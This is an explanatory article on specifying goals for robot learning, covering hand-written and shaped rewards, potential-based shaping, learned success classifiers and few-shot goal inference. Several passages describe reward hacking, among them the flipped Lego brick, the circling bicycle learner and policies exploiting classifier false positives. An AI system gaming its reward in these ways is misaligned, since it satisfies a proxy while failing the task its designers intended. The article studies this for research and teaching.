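# Reducing hand-written rewards for robots: learned success classifiers and other quick ways to convey a goal

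## What a robot must be told: rewards, goals and success classifiers

A robot that learns by trial and error, or plans by predicting the results of its actions, needs an objective, a rule that gives a numerical score for how well it has done. The learning or planning algorithm then searches for behaviour that maximises this score. Engineers have usually written the objective by hand for each task, and have often had to add sensors to measure what the rule needed. Over the past decade several research groups have looked for quicker ways to convey a goal, such as a few photographs of the finished task, some yes-or-no answers, or a sentence. Many of these methods rely on a success classifier, a learned model that estimates from the robot's own observations whether the task is done.

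One example task is for a robot arm with a camera to put a mug on a coaster. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a real arm a version of this task in which it pushed the mug across a table.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the world is in some state at each time step, which here includes the positions of the mug, the coaster and the arm. The robot takes an action, such as moving its hand two centimetres to the left. The world then changes to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, a single number that the reward function computes from what happened. The policy is the rule that turns the robot's observations into its next action. Learning means adjusting the policy over many attempts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*,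 describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want rather than exactly how it should behave. In the mug example, this means the designer doesn't specify which side the arm should approach from.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the algorithm needs a way to add them up. The usual quantity is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes late rewards count for less. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the robot reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route wins. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and nothing would favour moving towards a mug that is several steps away.

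The simplest reward for the mug is 1 when it stands on the coaster and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, which is easy to state but hard to learn from. An arm that starts with more or less random movements may never get the mug onto the coaster, and while every attempt scores 0, the algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. A shaped reward also gives credit for intermediate steps, such as bringing the hand to the mug and the mug closer to the coaster. The learner then gets feedback early, but it may keep collecting reward for these steps and never finish the task. The overview's example is a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Raising the reward without doing what its author intended is called reward hacking.

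There is a mathematical remedy for this particular fault. Let Φ(s) measure how promising a state s is, for instance as the negative of the distance between mug and coaster. If the extra payment for going from state s to state s′ has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then the payments along any path cancel, except for a constant that does not depend on the policy. With γ close to 1, pushing the mug five centimetres closer earns about five points and pushing it back costs about five, so going to and fro gains nothing. The remedy presupposes that somebody can compute Φ, which in this case means knowing where the mug is. Most shaped rewards lack this form anyway. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey about language models, warns that each additional shaping term gives the policy one more thing to exploit, and the warning seems to hold for robots just as well.

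### Planning with a predictive model

A robot can also choose its actions without first learning a policy for the task. It then needs a model, learned from earlier movements of the arm, that predicts the next camera image (or a compressed version of it) from the current image and a proposed action. A planner generates many short action sequences, uses the model to predict the outcome of each and scores the outcomes with the objective. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. *WB-RSI* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, uses a scorer that measures, for example, how high an object has risen during a grasp. It then checks the actual result with real sensor readings.

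A robot that plans still needs a good objective. Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026), in *PILOT*, gave a planner a real photograph of the finished scene and scored each predicted outcome by the squared distance between compressed versions of the predicted image and the photograph. The robot never succeeded in 80 trials of four pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a cup into a bowl. The planner looked only two steps ahead, and reaching for a cup at first makes the scene look less like the photograph. The planner succeeded in 55.0% of trials when it aimed for intermediate pictures from a video-generating model, and in 68.8% when a trained policy also suggested where to start the search. The policy alone succeeded in 13.8%.

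### Why "mug on coaster" is hard to write as a formula

If the robot had the coordinates of both objects, the reward would take one line of code that returns 1 if the mug is upright and its centre is within two centimetres of the coaster's centre, and 0 otherwise. A robot with only a camera does not have these coordinates. The arm in the experiment by Singh and colleagues received colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, each made up of 21,168 numbers, none of which is the position of the mug. These numbers also change when the light changes or the arm casts a shadow, even if the mug stays still.

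Someone therefore has to build a vision system that finds the mug and the coaster, or add sensors that measure something close to success. Earlier projects used thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture to track objects and an accelerometer on a door handle. This work serves a single task, and the next task may need a different device. Singh and colleagues add that a hand-built vision system defeats much of the purpose of learning directly from images.

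Rewarding what the robot can easily measure does not help much either. When the same group had an arm drape a cloth over a box and rewarded it for bringing its hand to the right place, the hand got there but the cloth did not end up over the box. The problem is smaller in simulation, where a program can read the position of every object. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore regard written rewards as practical mostly in simulators and specially instrumented workspaces.

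### Ways to convey a goal

Writing a reward function by hand requires an expert and access to the quantities in the formula. The function leaves out any condition its author did not think of, such as whether the mug may lie on its side.

A goal image is a single photograph of the finished scene. It doesn't specify which features matter, such as the mug's position, and which don't, such as the arm's pose. It also shows only one way to succeed. In another task that Singh and colleagues tried, a book could go into any of several empty slots on a shelf, and a single photograph can't show that every slot is acceptable.

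To give a demonstration, a person steers the robot's arm, by remote control or by hand, or does the task in front of a camera. A demonstration shows the procedure as well as the result, but not which parts of the movement are necessary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose robot in *HOST* follows a video of a person doing the task, point out that video also does not convey contact forces.

To compare two attempts, a person only has to say which was better. This is useful for failed attempts, because it is hard to score how much progress they made, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Robometer*. The answers rank the attempts but don't show when the task is done. This approach can also require many comparisons. An earlier system that Singh and colleagues cite needed about a thousand, even in simulation.

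Examples of success are photographs of several finished scenes, with the mug turned differently and the arm in different places, so that a learner can work out what the scenes have in common. They don't show how to reach the goal, and because they include no near misses, they don't show the boundary between success and failure either. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, still preferred to ask users only for successes, arguing that collecting failures is time-consuming and counter-intuitive for most people.

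A person can give a robot a goal in one sentence, but how much that sentence leaves unsaid depends on the speaker. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and collected the 750 instructions they would have given to another person. The instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one manipulation and only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. People stated every manipulation separately in the short tasks, but only about a fifth of the manipulations in the long ones. Xu and Wu then tested π0.5, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction named every action, object and destination, but in only 22.8% when the instruction conveyed just the intention behind each manipulation and left the robot to fill in details that a human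 listener would infer.

### Success classifiers

A success classifier is a function f that takes an observation o, such as a camera image, and returns the estimated probability that the task is done:

ŷ = f(o), with 0 ≤ ŷ ≤ 1

To train a success classifier, people collect observations and label each as a success or a failure (a negative example). Training adjusts a neural network until it gives high values to the successes and low values to the failures. Nobody has to specify where the mug is or how to find it. The method relies on the fact that people can usually see at once whether a mug is on a coaster, even if they could not write a program to check.

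The classifier's output can be the whole reward. Singh and colleagues used its logarithm, log f(o), which is about −4.6 at a probability of 0.01, −0.7 at 0.5 and close to 0 near certainty. Since the probability often rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, this reward is partly shaped, even though nobody designed the steps. Xie and colleagues were more cautious and gave no reward below a threshold, so only confident predictions of success produced one.

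The classifier's output can also be one term of a larger objective, alongside penalties for each step or for pressing too hard, or it can signal when to stop. Xie and colleagues chained several classifiers in this second way, so that the robot worked on one arrangement of objects until the classifier detected success, then went on to the next. The two uses often occur together with other learned scores. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a published recipe that penalizes each step, adds a progress score (an estimate of how much of the task is done) and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6.

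A fourth use is filtering training data. Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded attempts, and a classifier can pick out the attempts worth imitating from a large collection.

False positives, failures that the classifier scores as successes, matter most. When the classifier filters training data, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out, a false positive enters the training set as a good example, and the policy imitates a failed attempt. When the classifier serves as a stop signal, a false positive sends the robot on to the next job with the mug still beside the coaster. When it supplies the reward, the damage grows with training. Suppose a classifier errs on only one test image in a thousand, and that image shows the gripper hiding the coaster from the camera. The reward is high there, so the policy learns to return the arm to that position, until perhaps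 most attempts end in it. This is classifier exploitation, a form of reward hacking in which the policy learns to reach states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Accuracy on a fixed set of test images is therefore a weak guide to how well a classifier will work as a reward. A planner can have the same problem, since it picks whichever predicted outcome scores highest.

The opposite error, scoring a success as a failure, can slow learning because it withholds a reward the robot has earned, but it does not draw the policy towards a wrong state. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute exploitation to false positives. They consider a classifier trained in advance safe only if its negative examples cover the whole range of states the robot might reach, which is a demanding requirement. *PAKT* (2026) attempts partial coverage. For each task, a person steered the robot through short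 runs and held down a button whenever the scene counted as a success, which produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a part not fully inserted or a memory module touching the wrong slot.

### The cost of one more task

Labelling 4,500 images is tolerable for one task in a factory. For a robot that should learn hundreds of tasks, the total human work is roughly

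total = S + N × c

where N is the number of tasks, c the work that each added task requires and S the shared work that people do once for all of them. When N is large, c decides whether the approach is practical, and it can be worth spending a great deal on S to bring c down. Few-shot goal inference, in which data from earlier tasks let a classifier pick up a new goal from a handful of pictures, is one such exchange.

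Imitation learning, which needs no reward, shows how much the time needed to teach a robot can vary. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of teaching an arm a new task. Recording 50 demonstrations and retraining a policy on them took 4.0 to 4.9 hours per task, part of it computing time. Their own system needed one video of a person, 29 seconds long on average, and succeeded in 62% of trials, against 56% for the best retrained policy. For 300 tasks, the first method would take at least 1,200 hours, while the videos would take about two and a half. Their system also relied on 193,462 recorded robot movements and 5,847 videos of people, which are shared across tasks. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar time per task with a different method, teaching 1,000 everyday tasks in under 24 hours of a demonstrator's time, or less than 90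 seconds each.

Such figures leave out part of c. At a success rate of 62%, somebody still has to deal with the 38% of attempts that fail. With a learned reward, somebody also has to find out when the reward is wrong. If a policy exploits its classifier, the recorded reward is high, so a person has to watch the robot to notice the fault, then collect new examples and train again. This can add a lot of work to a goal that took only five photographs to convey.

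## A reward written by hand: stacking Lego bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a gripper with three fingers. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, and at every step the policy set the speeds of all nine joints. The simulator supplied the position and orientation of both bricks, so the robot didn't have to find them in a camera image. Even so, the team needed several tries to write a reward that produced stacking.

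### Why the simple reward failed

The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. A sparse reward like this was enough to learn either half of the task separately. The first successful policies appeared after about 300,000 steps when the arm only had to lift a brick 3 cm off the table, and after about 200,000 when it started with the brick in its gripper and only had to stack it. But the arm learned nothing from a sparse reward on the full task, because an arm moving at random almost never grasps a brick, carries it and places it accurately within 7.5 seconds.

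Popov and colleagues therefore added payments for intermediate stages:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the distance shrinks |
| Gripper in a small box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Holding the first brick and approaching the second | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the distance shrinks |
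| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They tested these terms in several combinations. With rewards for only grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made this much faster, but the arm still did not learn to stack. It learned to stack only with the full set, including the two terms that rise with proximity. Training took fewer than 10 million steps, which would take less than ten hours on 16 real robots. In 1,000 trials from random starting positions, the learned policies stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

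The team was also able to keep the sparse reward by starting attempts at random points along the successful runs of an already trained controller. The arm then often started close to the goal, and it learned the whole task in about a million steps. This method shifts the expert's work from the reward to the starting positions, since somebody must first provide a controller or a person who can do the task.

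### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues mention three faults they met while designing the reward. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. This can happen even when stacking earns more overall. Under the final reward, hovering over the second brick for a whole attempt would earn at most 75 points, while having the bricks stacked for the last 100 steps earns 100. But the policy has to get through a stretch of lower reward before it can reach the higher one.

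In the third fault, which became a well-known example of reward hacking, the arm turned the brick upside down instead of lifting it. The paper attributes this only to a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) adds that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Flipping the brick put that face on top, which raised the measured height by about the height of the brick without any stacking.

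The fault was in a draft of the reward, and the team corrected it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a more complete description of the goal would have to require that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are obvious to anyone who has seen the flipped brick, but a designer who pictures only upright bricks has no reason to write them down. For this one new task, experts needed several rounds of writing reward terms, training a policy, watching what it did and fixing the formula.

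### What the reward needs on a real robot

Popov and colleagues note that the same reward would require extra equipment to locate the bricks on a real table. Other tasks need different devices, such as the thermal cameras, motion capture and door-handle accelerometer mentioned earlier, or the scale used to judge pouring in a project Xie and colleagues cite.

Hand-written rewards can work well. Popov and colleagues describe an earlier project in which two real robots learned to open a door in about two hours. Its reward had only two terms, the distance from the robot's hook to the handle and the difference between the door's angle and the desired one. But the arm and the door started in the same position every time, which made the task easier.

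Each device also measures a proxy for success, which can be incomplete. A scale under a glass weighs the liquid that lands in the glass but not what spills beside it. Singh and colleagues add that such a measuring system does not improve as the robot learns. If it confuses two objects, it will keep confusing them however much the policy improves.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Popov and colleagues warn that extra rewards usually change which behaviour is best. The exception is the addition described earlier, F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is called the potential of state s. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that for any choice of Φ, the optimal policies are the same with and without this addition.

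Written out along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot can't change where it starts, so the ranking of its options stays the same. Klassen (2016) points out in a lecture on the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

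A loop of three states shows how other bonuses go wrong. Suppose a brick can be on the table, between the robot's fingers or in the air. The robot can grip the brick, lift it and then either stack it, which ends the attempt, or drop it back on the table. To discourage wasted time, the robot loses 1 point each time it grips, lifts or drops the brick. It gains 10 points for stacking it. To help the robot learn, a designer adds a flat bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal. The last column instead uses potentials of 0 on the table, 3 in the fingers, 6 in the air and 9 when stacked, with no discounting (γ = 1).

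| Move | Task reward | With flat bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lift | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| One loop (grip, lift, drop) | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Stack | 10 | 13 | 13 |

A robot that goes straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 13 = 17 points under both schemes. With the flat bonus, each loop of lifting and dropping the brick adds 3 points. A robot that drops the brick once before stacking it earns 20, and the best policy is to keep looping for as long as time allows. With potentials, a robot that drops the brick loses the 6 points it earned on the way up, so each loop loses 3 points overall, as it did under the original reward.

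The same thing happened in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that any such bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

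The theorem wouldn't have prevented the flipped brick. It guarantees that the addition doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, whatever that reward is. If the original reward increases with the height of the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick is a good policy both before and after the addition.

The designer must still choose Φ. The ideal choice would be the highest total reward obtainable from each state, because learning then becomes easy, but anyone who knew those totals would already have solved the task. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best policy in reasonable time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the added rewards have the same effect as starting from different initial estimates of how good each action is. A potential is therefore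 like a first guess, which can save a great deal of training if it is good but may well waste some if it is poor.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

In a survey of 24 experts reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The paper also examines the effects of this practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

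Booth and colleagues allowed nine possible values for each number in the reward function and removed the functions that were plainly wrong, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one setting, such as the discount factor γ, and ranked the functions again. The two rankings barely agreed, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that how well a reward function works depends on the settings used in training. One function did badly at γ = 0.99 and roughly five to twenty times better at γ = 0.8.

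Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 reward functions written by human experts, agreement between any two of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these functions, the average score was 232,055 under one algorithm and 107 under another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that a reward that works best in the set-up where its author tuned it does worse than some other reward across a wider range of set-ups. Overfitting also makes published comparisons between algorithms hard to trust, since the reward may suit whichever algorithm the researchers used while writing it.

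In the second part of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. The sparse reward would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the intended behaviour. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

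Their spoken comments suggest why. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was and assigned a number to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant made the same mistake as in the brick loop by giving a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the reward seems reasonable, since drinking is a step towards eating.

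Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) overfitted their reward. Their criterion was broad, since they counted a participant if any reward the person had tried and rejected did clearly better than the final choice with any one of three standard algorithms, including ones the person may never have used. The rankings of the 5,196 functions are stronger evidence, although they come from a single grid world. The paper recommends defining the reward twice, once to state the task and measure success, and once as a setting to tune along with the algorithm.

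### The case for written rewards

Hand-written rewards are still useful, partly because people can read them. Once Popov and colleagues had seen the flipped brick, they could trace the fault to one reference point and change it, which is rarely possible with a neural network that has learned to score images. In simulation, a hand-written reward is also exact, because it uses the true positions and forces. It needs no labelled pictures and takes very little computation, even in thousands of simulated worlds at once. Because it is ordinary program code, a language model can draft it, as in the Eureka system.

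*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to keep the written reward without taking it literally. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for this and tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, without thinking of lava. A robot that maximises her reward may drive straight through lava the first time it encounters it. The proposed method treats the reward as evidence of what she wanted, but as good evidence only for the kind of terrain on which she tested it.

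The reward is a weighted sum of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the engineer wrote and w a candidate for the weights she really had in mind. The method assumes

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ])

where the expectation covers the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. In words, she probably wrote a formula that led to good behaviour there, and β expresses how competent a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each candidate w. Since the training maps contain no lava, a candidate that heavily penalises lava fits her formula as well as one that ignores it. The planner then draws a sample of candidates and picks the route whose score is best under the least favourable of them, which leads around the lava.

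In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the formula literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical features per cell. Every method did much worse when the engineer's formula relied on a terrain classifier. On a map with many lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target.

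The cautious planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the engineer would have liked. The method has to solve planning problems repeatedly during inference, and it works only if the candidates include something close to the true reward. The experiments also used simulated designers, though the results of Booth and colleagues fit the central assumption fairly well, since their experts' rewards worked far more often in easy layouts than in hard ones.

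This method would probably not have helped with the Lego brick. It treats the behaviour that the formula produces in training as evidence of what the designer wanted. The fault appeared in the training environment itself, so the method would have taken the flipped brick as evidence that she wanted bricks flipped.

### Nineteen terms for walking

Hand-written rewards remain normal for legged robots, which mostly learn in simulation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, to walk at whatever speed and in whatever direction a user commands. Their reward has 19 terms, five positive and 14 negative. Grouped by purpose, with weights in brackets, they are:

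| Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|
| Follow the command | linear velocity (5), angular velocity (5) |
| Step properly | gait (10), time feet spend in the air (5), foot clearance (5), uneven air time (−1), foot slippage (−1) |
| Keep the body steady | orientation (−5), rolling and pitching motion (−2) |
| Move smoothly and economically | change of action (−1.5), deviation from normal stance (−0.75), joint velocity (−0.015), torque (−0.0005), joint acceleration (−0.0002) |
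| Avoid damage and scraping | joint position limit (−100), joint velocity limit (−10), thigh contact (−10), calf contact (−1), foot force (−0.00002) |

Only two of the 19 terms describe the task. The others describe how a well-behaved robot walks, and some reflect earlier failures. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set the weight of −100 after previous policies pushed joints to their limits for a single time step, and they penalised calf contact because the robot scraped its lower legs along the ground when walking backwards. The weights differ by a factor of five million, partly because the terms have different units. Some formulas also contain numbers set by hand, such as a foot clearance of 8 cm.

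The policy trained for about three hours in 4,096 parallel simulations on one graphics card, then worked on the real robot without further training. It followed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller and kept the robot on its feet through three increasingly hard kicks.

Other recent rewards are similar. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 23 terms, 19 of them penalties. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises a humanoid for landing with a foot force above 1,100 newtons or a foot speed above 1.5 metres per second. Somebody had to choose those limits for that robot. Differences between robots can matter a great deal when one model is used for several of them. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), training on a group of four-legged robots failed completely unless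 the method first put their rewards on a common scale.

A reward may not need so many terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) say that the usual 20 or more terms make rewards hard to tune and training brittle. They added terms only as they found they needed them, and ended up with fewer than ten. Nearly the same reward worked for two different humanoids and three learning algorithms, which is encouraging after the findings of Booth and colleagues. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, so the team could test changes to the reward quickly.

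Hand-written rewards suit walking unusually well because engineers write the reward once, and the resulting policy covers every speed and direction within its range. Weeks of tuning can therefore be useful for years. But a robot that handles household objects gets a new goal each time somebody wants an object moved, and for most of those goals nobody will write a reward with even ten terms.

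## Learning a new goal from five pictures: few-shot goal inference

Xie and colleagues wanted a way to give a robot a new goal without having to write a reward, fit a sensor or label hundreds of images. A person supplies five photographs of the finished scene, and the system turns them into a success classifier. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the classifier as its objective. Xie and colleagues call the method few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), where "few-shot" means learning from a handful of examples.

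### Why photographs alone are not enough

Suppose the goal is to have a fork to the right of a plate. A goal image doesn't show which features matter, so a planner that compares predicted images with the goal image also tries to match the positions of the plate and the robot's arm. The arm covers many more pixels than the fork, so matching the arm's position can improve the overall match more than moving the fork does.

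Xie and colleagues tested two such comparisons. One compared images pixel by pixel. The other compared versions compressed by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Both methods received all five photographs and used whichever was closest. Videos on the project's UC Berkeley website show their failures. In one task, the arm pushed a blue bowl to where the bowl stood in one of the photographs, although only its position relative to another object mattered. In another, the planner using pixel distance tried to match the arm's position and completed the task by accident. When there were other objects on the table, the planner using compressed images matched only the arm and ignored all the objects.

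A classifier can represent what all five pictures have in common, whereas a method that compares the scene with one picture at a time gains little from having more of them.

Training a success classifier from scratch would take many labelled images for each task. With only five images of success and none of failure, a neural network can fit its training data perfectly by classifying every image as a success.

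### Learning from earlier tasks

FLO makes up for the missing images with data from other tasks. This is meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. Finn's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Learn with Gradients* (2018), includes an earlier version of the FLO experiments. In it, Finn observes that a typical image collection holds 6,000 pictures of each of 10 kinds of object, while people see something closer to 10 examples of each of 6,000 kinds.

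The technique underneath is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). It searches for starting weights from which one or a few ordinary training steps produce a good model for a new task. Concept acquisition through meta-learning (CAML) is a version in which those few steps use only positive examples, and FLO applies CAML to goals. Training goes through the following loop:

1. Pick an earlier task, such as "cup to the left of the bowl", for which people have labelled images of both successes and failures.
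2. Draw a few of the successes.
3. Starting from the shared weights θ, take one training step that raises the network's output on these successes. The result is a set of adapted weights θ′ for this task.
4. Run the adapted network on other images from the same task, both successes and failures, and measure its error.
5. Adjust the shared weights θ so that this error would have been smaller, then repeat with another task.

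The third step is

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇θ Σ L(yₙ, f(oₙ; θ)), summed over the chosen successes of task i

Here f(o; θ) is the network's estimated probability that image o shows a success, yₙ is the label (always 1 in this step) and α is the step size. L is the cross-entropy loss, which equals −log f for a success and −log(1 − f) for a failure. ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights θ. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights towards a lower loss.

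The fourth and fifth steps together solve

min over θ of Σᵢ Σ L(yₙ, f(oₙ; θ′ᵢ)), where the inner sum runs over the held-out successes and failures of task i

The error depends on the adapted weights θ′, but the algorithm changes the starting weights θ. It therefore has to calculate how a small change in θ would affect the θ′ that the training step produces.

When a user brings a new goal, only the third step remains. The system uses the five photographs to make one update from the shared weights, which produces a classifier for that goal.

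### How five successes can rule out failures

A classifier trained only on successes would be expected to raise its output for every image after a single update on five examples. Meta-training discourages this because the fourth step includes failures. Starting weights that lead to such a rise produce large errors on those failures, so the fifth step moves away from those weights.

A made-up classifier with two inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Let r be +1 if the fork is to the right of the plate and −1 if it is to the left, and let a be the arm's position, also between −1 and +1. The classifier computes z = b + w₁r + w₂a and converts z into a probability of success with the usual S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the starting weights are b = −2 and w₁ = w₂ = 0. Every image then gets a probability of 0.12, so the classifier initially labels every image a failure.

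The user supplies five pictures with r = +1 and arm positions that average 0. One step with α = 0.5 adds about 2.2 to both b and w₁, and leaves w₂ at 0. A scene with the fork on the right now has z = 2.4 and scores 0.92. With the fork on the left, the two changes cancel, so z is still −2 and the score stays at 0.12. The classifier therefore rejects this failure even though it was given no examples of failure for this task.

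The example works because it was set up with "failure" as the default and an input, r, that had opposite signs for left and right. In FLO, a network has to find such features in the image by itself, and it learns to do this through meta-training. The arm's position, a, can also mislead the classifier. If a had been +1 in all five pictures, w₂ would have risen as much as w₁, and the classifier would have scored the right arrangement at only 0.55 when a was −1. Xie and colleagues therefore placed the arm at random in their training images. Starting weights that let the arm's position influence the result then cause errors on the held-out images, and meta-training suppresses that influence.

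The network's design also suits goals that are spatial relations. After three layers of image filters, the network converts each filter's response into the image coordinates where that response is strongest, so the final layers work with positions.

This method depends on the new goal having something in common with the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues note that if every task involved a completely different visual concept, meta-training would probably teach the network nothing useful. But they expect many practical goals to share patterns. For instance, whether an object is in a container doesn't depend on where the container stands.

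### From probability to reward

The simplest reward is the probability itself. Xie and colleagues found that this worked reasonably well, but the network's probabilities were not always reliable, so they set the reward to zero below a threshold and used the predicted probability as the reward above it. With a threshold of 0.8, a scene that scores 0.75 gets a reward of 0, and a scene that scores 0.92 gets a reward of 0.92. They chose the threshold by testing several values on a separate set of tasks.

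Finn's thesis describes one more precaution, giving the reward only when two consecutive camera frames pass the threshold. This removes false positives that last a single frame, but not those that persist as long as the arm stays in a certain position.

Unlike the logarithm that Singh and colleagues used, a threshold makes the reward sparse again. *PAKT* still uses one, giving a reward of 1 when its classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

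For a goal with several parts, the user supplies five pictures for each part, and the robot uses the resulting classifiers one after another. Xie and colleagues used this method to arrange three objects, and suggest that it could be used to set a table.

### Arranging objects with a real arm

The main experiment used a Sawyer, a single-armed industrial robot. To collect training images, the team photographed pairs of objects in many relative positions, adding unrelated objects to about a third of the scenes. Each earlier task was one relation, such as the first object being to the left of the second, so the same photograph could be a success for one task and a failure for another. This gave 122 tasks with about 25 successes and 45 failures each, with more failures because there are more ways to miss a goal than to reach it.

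The robot planned its actions with a video-prediction model trained on the robot's earlier movements. The classifier therefore had to work on predicted images as well as real ones.

The test consisted of 20 tasks with 10 pairs of objects, none of which had appeared in training. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which reports the same experiment as part of a larger planning system, adds that the goals were chosen from the eight compass directions. A trial counted as a success if more than half of one object was in the correct position relative to the other, a standard too lenient for a task like inserting a plug.

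FLO clearly outperformed both image-comparison methods. Xie and colleagues attribute about half of its failures on single tasks to the planner, for example when the predicted video showed a success that didn't happen. They conclude that the planner could have achieved at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable objective. If those planner failures make up the remaining 15%, the robot failed on about 30% of single tasks and succeeded on roughly 70%.

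The earlier version in Finn's thesis used 92 training tasks instead of 122. The same reasoning gives 75% there instead of 85%, which implies a success rate of about half. More training tasks may explain the later improvement, but with 20 test tasks the difference is about four trials.

Unfamiliar objects lying nearby were the most common cause of the classifier's errors. The thesis also shows a robot that stopped moving an object too early because the classifier scored a diagonal arrangement as the goal. In a two-part task, an error like this makes the robot start the second part before finishing the first. Finn suggests training on more diagonal arrangements and a wider range of stray objects.

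### Shaping a rope, and exploiting the classifier

In the second experiment, a simulated gripper had to push a string of pearls into a given shape, regardless of the string's position and colour. A program created the training tasks by moving the gripper at random. Whenever a pearl had moved more than 10 cm, the program saved the new shape as a goal, then generated more examples of success by shifting the string across the table, recolouring it and disturbing its shape slightly. The examples of failure were successes from other tasks, plus 1,000 images from random movements.

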